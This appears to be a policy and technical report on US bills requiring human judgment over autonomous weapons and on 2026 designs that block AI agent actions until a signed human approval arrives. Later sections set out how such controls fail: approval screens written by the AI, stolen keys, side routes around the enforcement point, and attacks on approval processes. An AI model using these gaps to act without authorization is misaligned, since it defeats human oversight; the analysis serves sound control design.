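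The next, stricter clause requires a commander or operator to verify "any target" with a second source whenever the armed forces use such a system in the five years after enactment. No other bill explicitly requires a human act for every target. Read literally, the clause would rule out an attack by a weapon that picks its target after launch, unless a person could check the target first. But the bill leaves the timing of the check to the secretary's procedures, and nothing in it would prevent the weapon from firing before the check. Verifying a target is also narrower than authorizing an attack, since an analyst can confirm that a building is a barracks without deciding that anyone should bomb it.

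Gillibrand's bill would instead bar the department from developing, buying, fielding or using autonomous weapons, with some exceptions. For attack, it would allow only semi-autonomous weapons, for which an operator selects the targets. That exception excludes any weapon with a mode in which it is "intended" to function autonomously. The ban would therefore cover some of the weapons that Tan describes as semi-autonomous only by doctrine, but it might not cover a weapon with an autonomous capability that its makers say nobody intends to use.

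The same bill also classes AI that supports lethal targeting, including software that only recommends targets, as "high-consequence". An official at the level of under secretary or above must approve each such application in writing before operational deployment. This is an affirmative authorization, but it covers the application as a whole rather than each target, so the program may recommend thousands of targets under one approval. After approval, a named person must have the training, information and practical ability to stop the program, though the bill weakens this requirement by adding "as appropriate to the application".

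Schiff's HALO Act is the only one of the six bills to use the words "human authorization". It requires a weapon to have limits on its targets, area, time and actions, and the weapon may not expand them without explicit human authorization. Strikes within the limits need no further approval. An exception for fast defensive systems applies when there is too little time for "individual human authorization of each engagement". This implies that other systems need authorization for each engagement, but no clause in the bill requires it.

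The bill's designated commander may also be far from the fighting. The bill defines this person as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. For a drone squadron in the Middle East, that could be a four-star officer at a headquarters in Florida, who could hardly judge each shot. The phrase "each engagement or class of engagements" would let that officer take responsibility for many engagements at once. Under Schiff's bill, designers would still have to build real limits into the weapon, which is more than most of the other bills require.

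One of the HALO Act's design clauses could be read literally as allowing a weapon to act unlawfully after a commander's independent review. The clause requires that review before the weapon attacks previously unauthorized targets, which is sensible, but also before "taking actions contravening applicable law". Schiff can hardly have meant that a review would make an unlawful strike acceptable, and another part of the bill forbids unlawful uses of AI outright.

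### Definitions that leave the human role open

The Coons–Reed bill ranks autonomous weapons by risk but does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment", a term that Directive 3000.09 also leaves undefined. The bill provides that for an autonomous weapon these levels "shall consist of two levels". A Level 1 weapon poses little or no risk to human life if it fails, and a Level 2 weapon poses a moderate to high risk. The bill places no additional requirements on the operator of a Level 2 weapon.

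Kelly's bill defines "ultimate human responsibility" as the ability to exercise "informed human agency". This includes the ability to supervise the weapon's use of force, intervene in it or end it, but only "when appropriate given system design". The bill attaches the same phrase to its design duties on supervision, intervention and manual control, which already apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". If a company built an attack drone with no radio link after launch, supervision in flight would arguably not be appropriate given the design, so the drone would comply without it. The engineers' choice would then determine how much human involvement the law required, though the bill is presumably meant to constrain that choice.

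Kelly may have had a good reason for the qualifying phrase. A torpedo or missile in its last seconds leaves no time for instructions, and without some qualification the bill might have outlawed uncontroversial weapons. A list of exempt weapons would have been a safer solution. S.4784 contains Kelly's term and his requirements for supervision, intervention and manual control. Liang's account does not establish whether the committee also kept the qualifying phrase, which may matter more than the requirements.

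### What the sponsors announced

Slotkin's bill would forbid the Defense Department to use AI when autonomous weapons apply lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". In *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026), her office said the bill bans firing autonomous weapons to kill "without human authorization" and ensures that humans authorize "when and how" they fire.

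Requiring human authorization is different from requiring an appropriate level of human judgment. A system can check for an authorization before it acts, but people usually decide afterwards whether the level of judgment was appropriate, and they may disagree. If an officer studies a valley, confirms that only enemy vehicles use the road and releases a drone to hunt there for six hours, the department could reasonably consider that appropriate judgment and supervision, especially if someone watched the video feed. Yet nobody would have authorized the individual shots, and a reader of the press release would probably have expected someone to.

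The House sponsors similarly claimed more than their bill's text provides. In *Barrett, Beyer, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Require Human Oversight* (2026), Barrett's office announced that under the bill no such weapon "can carry out" a deliberately lethal strike unless there is "meaningful human oversight" or a person in the loop to decide. This describes a weapon that cannot fire without human involvement, but the text orders the secretary to write procedures and does not include the word "meaningful".

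Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported that commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. The bill's text is looser, accepting "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". A report that a language model compiled partly from human observations would qualify. On the loosest reading, the limit on AI applies only to "data", so any second source would qualify, including another AI program. Congress could fix this by requiring evidence produced by a person or sensor independently of the system that proposed the target.

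That second-source check is also the bill's only protection against careless approval, and it expires after five years. In a release from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026), Sofia Guerra of the campaign group Win Without War warned of the consequences when systems fail through "bad data or rubber-stamp approvals". The check addresses bad data but does less to prevent rubber-stamping, because an operator can check the second source as mechanically as the first.

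Kelly's proposal also sounds stronger in press coverage than in its text. The committee adopted Kelly's amendment, which Small Wars Journal (2026) reported would effectively override President Trump's June memorandum by blocking the elimination of human involvement in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. A statute would outrank a rewritten directive. But if the amendment's wording follows Kelly's bill, it would guarantee only that commanders can exercise responsibility, and how much they can exercise would depend on the system's design. Kelly voted against the defense bill in committee despite the amendment, citing its $1.15 trillion cost.

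### Slotkin's one-year waiver

Slotkin's bill allows the secretary of defense to waive the lethal-force ban for a particular system for up to a year, and to renew the waiver for up to another year. The secretary cannot delegate the decision and must certify in writing that extraordinary circumstances affecting national security require the waiver. The secretary must also certify that the system is no more likely to produce a result "inconsistent with commander intent" than trained human operators doing equivalent work under equivalent conditions.

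This is the most precise test in any of the bills, and it could be demanding. Without records of how often human operators make mistakes in comparable conditions, the secretary could not honestly issue the certificate, and such records may be rare for a new kind of mission. Congress would also receive the results of realistic tests and the intended time and area of use.

The test still has weaknesses. It measures error against what the commander intended, so a strike that killed civilians as the commander expected would count as a success. It also compares error rates but ignores the total number of errors. If trained operators err in 2 of every 100 engagements, a weapon with the same rate qualifies, even if it carries out 1,000 engagements in the time a crew would need for 100 and so makes 20 mistakes instead of 2. Software also tends to repeat the same mistake in every copy, while tired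 operators make different ones.

Under this bill, the secretary must notify Congress within five days after issuing a waiver, and Congress could reverse it only by passing a law. The text sets no clear limit on how many times the secretary may renew a waiver.

The ban's waiver is slightly puzzling. If "appropriate" is as flexible as the US government has argued, less human judgment would be appropriate in an emergency, so no waiver would be needed. Slotkin's waiver makes sense only if she regards the standard as a minimum. If Congress passed the bill, government lawyers could use either reading, and they would usually not need the waiver under the flexible one.

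### The Coons–Reed exceptions

The Coons–Reed bill exempts ten categories from its policy, judgment and monitoring duties, and reviews. Most also appear in the directive, such as mines, unguided munitions and supervised systems that intercept missiles. The bill's exception for these interceptors is broader than those in Schiff's and Gillibrand's bills because it is not limited to the local defense of a base, ship or other platform.

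The tenth category, which is new, covers any weapon system that a human operator does not continuously monitor, if two conditions are met. The secretary must complete a review and find the weapon "safer and more reliable for the intended use" than verified alternatives with continuous human supervision. The secretary must then notify the congressional defense committees, and 30 days must pass without an objection from any of them.

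A weapon that passes does not have to be monitored, and its operators do not have to keep a means of switching it off. It also does not need to be verified again after three years, as other weapons do. The bill's ban on lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" still applies, because the exceptions do not cover it. But a commander can exercise judgment before launch, so an unmonitored weapon could satisfy the ban.

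A reasonable argument for this exception is that if good tests showed that an unsupervised weapon hit fewer wrong targets than a supervised one, requiring supervision would lead to more deaths. But the bill does not specify whether the weapon must be safer for civilians or for American troops, and those goals can conflict. The weapon also only has to outperform supervised systems that the department has already verified, so the standard is low if the only verified system is a poor one.

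Like an operator with a veto, the committees must act to stop the exemption. If they do nothing for 30 days, perhaps because Congress is in recess, it takes effect. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that one chamber of Congress cannot overturn an executive decision by itself, and an objection from a single committee might not hold up in court for the same reason. Even so, departments often defer to the committees that write their budgets.

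Gillibrand's bill would prohibit autonomous weapons outside its exceptions unless both chambers passed a joint resolution naming the weapon and its mission. The secretary's request would have to explain why weapons with a human in the loop cannot do the job. Committees would lose control of the resolution after 20 days and the Senate could debate it for at most 10 hours, which is quick for Congress. Approval would lapse after three years. In Baum and Laux's terms, this bill would give Congress a gate, while Coons and Reed's would give its committees only a switch.

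Gillibrand's bill still does not rule out attacks that no person approves individually. The request must describe the human judgment involved "even if the system operates autonomously during the engagement phase". A majority in both chambers, with the president's signature, could therefore authorize a weapon that selects its own human targets.

### Other ways out

Every bill except Slotkin's expressly makes some allowance for systems that intercept incoming weapons. The narrowest is in Schiff's HALO Act, which exempts such a system only when there is no time to authorize each engagement and death or serious injury to any person is not reasonably foreseeable. The exemption would usually cover a gun that defends an empty stretch of sea but might not cover one that scatters debris over a town. It also covers "unmanned aircraft systems". Schiff may have meant defenses against them, but the literal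 text could release some armed drones from the bill's main requirements.

The HALO Act also excludes systems whose "sole purpose and outcome" is to identify potential targets. A program that lists suspicious buildings would therefore not have to meet the bill's design and review requirements. Software that also ranks the buildings would be covered only if it forms part of a weapon system, because the bill excludes stand-alone programs. Gillibrand's approval requirement would have more effect on the planning software that militaries already use at scale.

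Schiff's bill gives the secretary no general waiver, but it is unclear about weapons already in service. It would require a review of every covered system within 180 days of taking effect, and the department would have to "immediately cease all use" of any system it could not attest is compliant. Yet the remediation plan for that system would have to include any justification for "continued use" in the meantime, and a separate report would have to give the legal justification for keeping non-compliant systems in the field. The department could cite these provisions to argue that it may keep using such systems.

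The House bill contains no waiver and exempts only missile defense and other systems that intercept weapons used against the United States or its forces. Kelly's bill protects interceptors "where human supervision remains part of the operational design", and for all other systems its qualifying phrases have largely the same effect as a waiver.

### Too weak, or too slow

Some critics think the bills barely restrict the Pentagon. One of them, González, quoted in the foreign policy magazine Responsible Statecraft, calls it "misleading" to suggest that the proposed legislation will "prohibit" the military's use of AI. The bills' texts support him. Slotkin's bill begins by declaring that the armed forces must "aggressively adopt" AI, and Coons–Reed would make it official policy to "maximize" its use. The main exception is Gillibrand's bill, which bans a class of weapons, but even it permits AI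 targeting software that a senior official has approved.

None of the six bills creates a penalty for a strike that violates its lethal-force clause, so enforcement would depend on military discipline and on how Congress responds to the reports it receives. Even if a bill did create one, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that an officer's level of judgment was not "appropriate".

The choice of reviewer also matters when the standard is this loose. Coons and Reed would assign the review to the under secretary for research and engineering, who must also consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding. The under secretary is Emil Michael, a former technology executive who, according to Responsible Statecraft, has staunchly advocated military use of AI. Schiff would keep the panel of three officials that Directive 3000.09 prescribes. Kelly prefers the director of operational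 test and evaluation, whose office is more independent of the programs it examines. But Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, while S.4784 would add to its work.

The Pentagon has argued that existing policy already keeps people in charge, and several of the bills borrow their central phrase from that policy. If the policy is sufficient, a statute that repeats it should do little harm. Its main effect would be to stop the department from dropping the standard on its own. That became a real possibility when Trump ordered the directive rewritten and told the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

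A better objection is that a statute can freeze a policy that needs to change. Slotkin's bill would require other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to follow the directive "dated January 25, 2023", so the department would need Congress to correct that text, even if everyone agreed it was wrong. The House bill avoids this by adding its duties to the directive "or any successor regulation". But a weaker successor would also count, and then only the bill's own clauses would set a minimum.

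The concern about speed is strongest for missile defense and moving targets. Most of the bills exempt missile defense but not moving targets. For planned strikes, the delay may be modest. If checking a target against a second source took ten minutes, checks for the 1,000 attacks reported for the first day of the Iran campaign would take about 167 hours of work, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts, which the US military could manage. But a missile launcher that will drive away in five minutes could escape under such a rule. The House sponsors seem to have anticipated the argument, since their bill would require the secretary to report within a year of enactment how far the new procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force.

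### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

Stand-alone bills on the military seldom pass, so the sponsors' best hope is the annual defense authorization act. The House and Senate versions differ substantially on autonomous weapons. According to Liang, the House version instructs the Pentagon to update its own directive and leaves it more discretion than the Senate version does. But the House version also covers decision-support software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the Pentagon would have to write or revise guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions on the use of force, including programs that develop targets or choose the munition. The Pentagon would decide what the guidelines contained.

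The House passed its version, H.R. 8800, by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, with an unrelated measure on voter eligibility attached, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). In the Senate, a motion to limit debate on whether to take up S.4784 failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, cited Trump's military actions involving Iran and the overall level of spending as obstacles, rather than autonomous weapons. Senate Republican leaders tried again with a new motion on 27 July, according to the legislation tracker LegiScan.

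By mid-November the Senate had not taken up its bill. Congress has enacted the defense act an average of 45 days after the fiscal year begins on 1 October, so this one is already later than usual. Both versions and the six separate bills lapse on 3 January 2027, when the present Congress ends. The Senate's lethal-force clause will survive only if negotiators agree on a common text before then and persuade the House to accept more detail than it voted for in July. If they adopted the House's approach instead, the Pentagon would continue to write its own rules on human judgment.

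## How a system can require and record a human authorization

If Congress required a person to authorize every strike, engineers would have to build a component that blocks the weapon until that person has authorized the strike. Researchers published several designs for such a component in 2026, mainly for software agents rather than weapons. Software agents are AI programs that send messages, move money or change computer systems on someone's behalf. The basic problem is the same in both cases, because a program can act faster than a person can read, so something outside the program has to make it wait.

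### From proposal to release

The AI first proposes an action, and the proposal has to be exact. "Attack hostile vehicles in the valley" leaves the choice of vehicle for later. An exact proposal would name the munition, the vehicle, its position and the time of the strike. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and Deng, 2026) requires the system to refuse a proposal if a detail that affects the outcome is missing, and to treat it as a new proposal if such a detail later changes.

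Software then puts the proposal into a fixed form, because the same request can be written in many ways, for example with an email's recipient listed before or after its subject. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) converts all such variants into one standard text and computes a hash from it, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. If anyone alters a relevant detail of the action, the fingerprint no longer matches. The later steps all refer to this fingerprint rather than to a loose description such as "the strike we discussed".

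Next, a program compares the proposal with rules that people wrote in advance, and permits the action, refuses it or holds it for a person. Wu and colleagues' design has two layers of rules. The root policy sets limits, and the operational policy can add restrictions but cannot remove any. For a weapon, the root policy might list hospitals and schools that nobody may strike. A local commander could add a mosque but not delete a hospital.

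In his Modern War Institute article, Oktenli proposes rules that depend on what an action could harm. A system could collect more sensor data or change position by itself, but a person would have to authorize a loitering munition to strike near protected civilian infrastructure. A loitering munition is a small armed drone that circles until it flies into its target. The system would also hand the decision to a human whenever its confidence in its sensor data fell or a proposed action did not fit its own assessment. An operator would see only four possible outcomes: the system acts, hands the decision to a human, holds or aborts.

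When the rules hold an action, the system sends the request and the evidence to a named officer. The officer approves it by digitally signing the action's fingerprint with a private key, a secret number stored in a device such as a smart card. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made with that private key and applies to this exact text. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, notes that a valid signature shows that the holder of the key approved the message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the mission is safe or correctly written.

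The signed approval goes to the enforcement point, a component that is separate from the AI model and blocks the action until it receives a valid authorization. In a weapon, this might be a chip on the firing circuit. The enforcement point checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with the action about to happen, confirms that the approval still applies, and then allows the action once.

The system also stores an authorization record. In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, Errico (2026) requires a signed receipt for every action, including actions the system refuses. The receipt must identify the action, the rule that applied, the people and programs involved, the approver's decision and when it was made, and the outcome. An investigator could then verify the receipt offline. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) examined ten toolkits for building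 and running AI agents and found none that produces an approval record an outsider could verify. The toolkits typically store an approval as an unsigned yes or no.

### The release condition

The enforcement point's final check can be written as a short formula:

*R*(*a*, *t*) ⇔ *P*(*a*, *t*) ∧ *S*(*a*, *e*) ∧ *F*(*e*, *t*) ∧ (*t*₀ ≤ *t* < *t*₀ + *d*) ∧ *U*(*t*)

The symbol ⇔ means "exactly when" and ∧ means "and". The other symbols have these meanings:

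- *R*(*a*, *t*): the enforcement point may release the exact action *a* at time *t*.
- *P*(*a*, *t*): the rules in force at time *t* allow the action.
- *S*(*a*, *e*): a valid signature from an authorized officer covers both the action and *e*, the evidence that the officer saw.
- *F*(*e*, *t*): the facts in that evidence on which the approval depends still hold at time *t*.
- *t*₀ and *d*: the moment when the officer signed, and how long the approval lasts.
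- *U*(*t*): nobody has used or revoked the approval before time *t*.

Because "and" joins all the conditions, a single failure blocks the action, so an officer's signature is necessary but not sufficient. The same is true in Wu and colleagues' example, in which an AI proposes to transfer 7,500 units of a digital currency from a company's account. The system requires evidence that the recipient is on an approved list, that the account holds enough money and that enough people have approved the transfer. It labels each piece of evidence valid, unknown, missing, expired or conflicting, and accepts only valid evidence. Under a similar rule, a weapon could not strike if one sensor identified the target as a tank and another as a tractor, even if an officer had signed.

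The formula above simplifies theirs and makes the officer's signature a separate condition. Their full formula also requires the version of the rules to be the same at the moment of use as at the moment of decision. If headquarters changed the rules of engagement in between, the system would have to decide again.

### What each property prevents

As Oktenli argues, the check has to run outside the model, where an enemy who deceives the model cannot reach it. He suggests anchoring it in hardware that the AI does not control. His version treats the AI as a black box and governs only its authority to act, so a unit could use the check with a system whose software it did not write and cannot fully inspect. Kodathala and colleagues propose testing whether an approval is independent by asking whether someone with complete control of the AI could produce one. A "yes" typed into the AI's own chat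 window fails this test because that person could produce it.

Authorization must also be an affirmative act, so that the system never treats an officer's silence as consent. The record must likewise distinguish specific approval from general permission. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design for identifying AI agents, each message carries one mark showing that the agent is acting within a standing mandate and a separate mark showing that a human approved this specific action. The second mark is valid only with the human's own signature. If a weapon's log used a single "authorized" entry for both, a reader could not tell whether an officer had examined a strike or it had merely fallen within the officer's general orders.

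Unless an approval is specific to one action, an officer's approval of a strike on one truck could release a strike on the next. Kodathala and colleagues point out that European payment rules address a similar problem. The code a customer enters for a remote payment must be linked to the amount and the payee, and changing either makes the code invalid. Many AI toolkits do not yet meet this standard. Of the eight approval mechanisms in which the researchers could measure this, four allowed the action to change after approval, and only three fully prevented such changes.

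The signature should also cover the evidence shown to the officer. If the AI writes the text on the approval screen, the officer is approving the AI's description of the action, which may omit an important detail. Kodathala and colleagues built a system called ASU (Agent Step-Up), which generates the screen directly from the proposed action and puts the AI's explanation in a box marked as untrusted. They tested it with 15 language models in place of human approvers. The models caught 30 percent of harmful requests when they read the AI's own account and 98 percent when they saw the generated screen. They also refused 16 percent of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The results do not show how well a human officer would do.

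It would also be harder to build such a screen for a weapon. Software can display an email's recipient with certainty because the recipient is part of the request. Identifying a vehicle as a rocket launcher requires an inference from sensor data, and the AI that proposes the strike may have made that inference itself. A trustworthy screen could show exactly where the munition will hit, but it could not guarantee what is there. Showing the raw image beside the AI's label would help, and storing both would let an investigator later see what information the officer had.

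An approval should be short-lived because the facts that justified it can change. A road that was empty at noon may be full of schoolchildren at three. A time limit is a crude safeguard, however, since conditions can change a second after the officer signs. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, therefore gives the agent's current authority a version number. In his example, a trading program receives authority for an order under version 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then leads to a lower trading limit, which creates version 42. The enforcement point rejects the order as out of date when it arrives, although nobody has edited the policy and the order was valid when it joined the queue.

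Limiting each approval to a single use matters most when communications are poor. If a radio sends the same approval twice to make sure it arrives, the weapon must not treat it as permission for two strikes. Fatmi tested a software version of this problem by sending one million copies of a request through 64 parallel processes, and the system never carried out the action twice.

A commander also needs to be able to revoke an approval, for example after learning that friendly troops have entered the area. In Wu and colleagues' design, a person's approval can contribute to an "execution grant", a permission for one action. The grant begins as "issued" and can change only once, to "consumed", "expired" or "revoked". If a revocation and an attempt to use the grant arrive almost simultaneously, the system puts them in order and only the earlier one takes effect, so it is always clear whether the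 commander was in time. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) also invalidates an approval automatically if the target, plan or state of the task changes, so no one has to notice the change and revoke it.

Finally, the system has to fail closed, meaning that it stops when authorization is missing or cannot be checked. Otherwise a broken radio or a crashed program would remove the human from the decision. Errico forbids any mode in which a failure bypasses the rules. He also requires a time limit on requests that wait for a human, but only recommends that the system refuse them when time runs out. For a weapon, refusal would have to be mandatory. Otherwise it could attack without approval once the time ran out, and the human could only veto the attack before then.

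### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a loitering munition is circling over a road. Its software is following a vehicle, labeled track 114, that it has classified as a truck carrying rockets. At second 0 the munition requests approval to strike. The rules require a human to approve every strike, and the munition must abort if no approval arrives within 30 seconds. It will be in position to attack at second 28.

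An officer sees the video, the classification, the vehicle's position and a map of nearby buildings, and signs at second 18. Her signature covers this munition, this track and the evidence on her screen, and her approval lasts for 15 seconds, until second 33. The 30-second limit was only for receiving an approval, so it no longer applies. If nothing changes, the munition can attack at second 28, five seconds before the approval expires.

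At second 25 the munition's camera gets a clearer view, and the software reclassifies track 114 as an ambulance. The officer approved a strike on a rocket truck, so *F*(*e*, *t*) is now false. The enforcement point cancels the approval eight seconds before it would have expired, and the munition aborts the strike. Even if the software returns to its first classification at second 27, the approval remains void. The munition has to send a new request, which should show the officer that the classification has changed twice, since that would be a good reason to refuse. The record now contains the request, the evidence, her signature at second 18, the change at second 25 and the abort.

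If the radio link fails at second 10, the officer may still sign at second 18, but her signature does not reach the munition. At second 30 the munition aborts because it has received no approval, which is the intended fail-closed behavior.

If the link fails at second 20 instead, the munition already holds a valid approval, and the outcome depends on what detects the ambulance. If the munition's own camera shows it at second 25, the onboard enforcement point can cancel the approval without contacting anyone. But if another drone spots the ambulance and reports it to headquarters, the officer's revocation cannot reach the munition, which attacks at second 28.

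The approval's short lifetime prevents the munition from beginning an attack after second 33, which reduces this danger but does not remove it. A stricter formula would also require the link to be working at the moment of release. The munition would then hold its fire at second 28, and the ambulance would be safe. But an enemy could stop any approved strike by jamming the link in the last few seconds. The commander has to choose between these risks before launch, because nobody can change the munition's settings once the link is gone.

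Wu and colleagues require the final check, the use of the grant and the effect to happen as one indivisible step, so that nothing can change between them. A database can do this for a transfer of money, but a strike takes time even with a perfect link. A munition that starts its dive at second 28 may need several seconds to reach the road, and in that time a bus could pull up beside the truck. Engineers could have the munition keep checking during the dive and turn away if a check fails, but only until it is too close to turn.

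### What the designers have built

The 2026 designs overlap a good deal, but they concentrate on different parts of the sequence, and some exist only on paper.

| Design | What it specifies | What its designers have built or measured |
|---|---|---|
| Faramesh (Fatmi) | A fixed form for each action, and a component that acts only on a matching signed decision | A prototype, tested on one workstation |
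| AARM (Errico) | Five possible decisions, rules for timeouts, and signed receipts | Nothing, because it is a specification for others to build |
| Execution grants (Wu and colleagues) | The conditions for issuing and using a permission that works once | A small reference program for one type of payment |
| Continuous authorization (Shajari) | Authority that shrinks or grows as the evidence for it changes | A set of tests with a simulated stockbroker |
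| ASU (Kodathala and colleagues) | An approval screen generated from the action, and a signature on the user's phone | A working gateway, a formal proof and 27,108 scripted trials |

Fatmi's measurements suggest that the system would add little delay. His prototype took a median of 2.24 milliseconds to put an action into fixed form, apply the rules and record the decision, and 95 percent of decisions took less than 10 milliseconds. In the invented example, almost all of the first 18 seconds would therefore be the officer's thinking time. The prototype blocked the action in all 200 tests in which a check timed out or someone triggered its emergency stop.

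Fatmi also defines "coverage" as the share of attempts that did not lead to an action without a valid signed decision, and he reports 0.9993 in normal operation. Taken literally, 7 attempts in 10,000 led to an unauthorized action. He attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test program introduced on purpose. A separate table is difficult to reconcile with his definition, because it reports no successes in tens of thousands of deliberate attempts to avoid the check. If 0.9993 were the true figure for a weapon, a force that made 1,000 attacks a day would carry out an unauthorized one about every day and a half.

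Wu and colleagues' tests gave cleaner results but covered less. Their program gave the expected answer in all 34 tests of its decisions and all 15 checks on the life of a grant. In each of 100 trials, 32 requests tried to use the same grant at once, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, a revocation and an attempt to use the grant ran at the same time, and the action never went ahead after a revocation. The results show that engineers can implement the rules consistently. Because all the tests ran inside a single program that kept its grants in memory, they don't show that a system spread across a headquarters, a radio network and several hundred drones would behave as well.

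ASU has the strongest supporting evidence. Its designers used a proof tool to show that, under three stated assumptions, an approval works only once and only for the action that the user signed. They also report that the separate phone in their design brought no measurable benefit over a trustworthy screen on the same computer. This suggests that what generates the approval screen matters more than which device displays it.

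AARM is the only one of the five built around the history of an agent's actions, so it comes closest to solving Oktenli's problem of steps that are harmless individually but dangerous together. An AARM system keeps a record of what the agent has done and uses it to judge each new action. For example, it may let an agent read customer records and send email, but block an email to an outsider straight after the agent has read the records. This depends on someone having foreseen the dangerous combination, or on a numerical estimate of how far the agent has drifted from its original task. Errico does not set a threshold for that estimate and says each user has to find one by experiment.

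Shajari proposes reducing an agent's authority when it meets conditions in which nobody has evaluated it, even if the agent itself is unchanged. This approach may suit weapons best, because a weapon's surroundings change faster than its software. A munition that had passed its tests in clear weather could lose the authority to attack when fog came in, and perhaps regain it later. So far he has tested the idea only with simulated trades, where prices and limits are available as numbers, whereas a weapon would first have to recognize reliably that it was in fog.

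*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) does discuss military use. It proposes that officers sign a mission plan as a machine-readable legal document, and that a chip in the drone apply the plan's clauses before each maneuver. The drone could do this without a radio link and return its records when it reconnects. The paper illustrates the chip with a fictional search-and-rescue exercise and leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. It also describes the commander's judgment as applying to each engagement "at the speed of the system". No commander can judge at that speed, so the chip would apply a judgment that the commander made earlier and wrote into the plan. That could be a good way to enforce limits, but it is not human approval of each strike.

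### Where the guarantee ends

An enforcement point controls only the actions that pass through it. *AID-Guard* (2026), another design for software agents, acknowledges this limit. Its guarantee covers only a declared list of the credentials, connections and programs that could produce the controlled effect, and whoever maintains the system has to keep that list up to date. In a military setting, the list may be hard to complete. For example, a drone could require an officer's approval to release its own warhead but still send a truck's coordinates to an artillery crew, who fire without checking for approval. The AI's proposal would then lead to a strike that the officer never approved, even though the control on the warhead worked.

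Keys are another weakness because the enforcement point verifies the key, not the person using it. Someone who obtained an officer's key could approve strikes, and the record would name the officer as the approver. Requiring signatures from two people reduces this risk, as long as no single administrator controls both accounts. Errico's specification assumes that the keys, the rules and the checking system are secure, and it treats human approvers as only partly trustworthy.

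A record can also be unreliable if the people who control an action also control the evidence about it. In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, Wu and colleagues distinguish the power to cause an action from five powers over the evidence about it: to produce it, vouch for it, preserve it, suppress it and declare it official. If a unit could both fire a weapon and delete entries from its log, others would have only its word that it had obtained approval. It would therefore make sense to send a copy of each record to an organization outside the chain of command, although this may be difficult for a secret operation.

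Commanders will also want an emergency override in case, for example, the only authorized officer is dead or the checking program has crashed. If the override skips the check, anyone who can use it can act without authorization. A better approach is to require separate authorization for the override, with different signers, a short lifetime and an automatic record. But each signature takes time, and an override that needs three may be too slow for an emergency. The designers of nuclear launch procedures have faced the same dilemma.

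Deliberate attacks can also defeat such checks. Kodathala and colleagues tried 12 types of attack on the approval process, and some succeeded against existing software. Even a system with secure keys, independent administrators and no gaps can operate without requesting approval, because the enforcement point holds an action for approval only if the rules require it. If a commander's rules permit strikes on any armored vehicle in a valley for the next six hours, the munition can attack one after another without any officer receiving a request.

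## Authorizing one strike, a class of targets or a whole mission

A commander who permits strikes on any armored vehicle in a valley for six hours has not approved any particular strike, and she may not learn of some strikes until they are over. Limits on place, time, target type and conditions form an engagement envelope, within which a commander approves force in advance. An envelope may be narrow enough to include only one truck or wide enough to cover a war. The authorization record could contain the same valid signature in both cases, so the signature does not show how much the signer had decided.

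### What a person knows when approving

Human approval can come years before a war, when officials sign off on a weapon's design, or seconds before a strike. Early approval allows more time to think, but the person approving knows less about the eventual target.

| What the person approves | What the person can know | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| One strike now | The live video, the target's position, the buildings nearby | What enters the area in the last few seconds |
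| One fixed target, to be hit tomorrow | Where it is and how the enemy uses it today | Whether the enemy will still be using it, and who will be nearby |
| An engagement envelope | The terrain, the usual traffic, the likely enemy positions | Which objects the weapon will strike, when and where |
| A whole mission, such as holding a mountain pass | The objective and the forces available | How many attacks there will be, and in what order |
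| A weapon's design | Test results, training data, intended uses | The war, the place and the commander |

An officer can approve a strike on a particular truck, or she can approve strikes on "rocket trucks in this district until dusk" and leave software to identify the vehicles that match. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, treats the second kind of approval as the core problem with autonomous weapons.

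### The case for deciding early

Advance approval is easiest to justify for missile defense, which leaves no time to approve each shot. The US Navy's Phalanx gun has been in service since 1980. According to Sari (2026), it searches for threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks the result without any operator input during the engagement. Most of the bills in Congress allow for such weapons, and almost everyone accepts advance approval in some cases, even though it has risks. ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, from a group of scholars who want limits on military robots, notes that the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen.

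The risk of jamming extends the argument to attack, since a drone with an approved envelope can carry on without its radio link.

Deveraux (2026) goes further in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, arguing that when a staff trained and certified on an autonomous weapon has planned a lawful engagement, the planning itself supplies the judgment needed to launch. In his view, people are always in control of these weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. He cites as precedents weapons that hunt critical targets, intercept missiles or, like mines, deny the enemy a piece of ground.

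The claim about control would also cover landmines. People design them and decide where to lay them, so by this reasoning a mine is under human control when a farmer steps on it 20 years later. Deveraux's practical proposals are better than this argument. He would require a checklist of restrictions for each mission and an investigation whenever a weapon hit something it should not have. He also warns against keeping the authority to launch at unnecessarily high levels of command, which makes sense if the judgment is supposed to come from people who know the mission.

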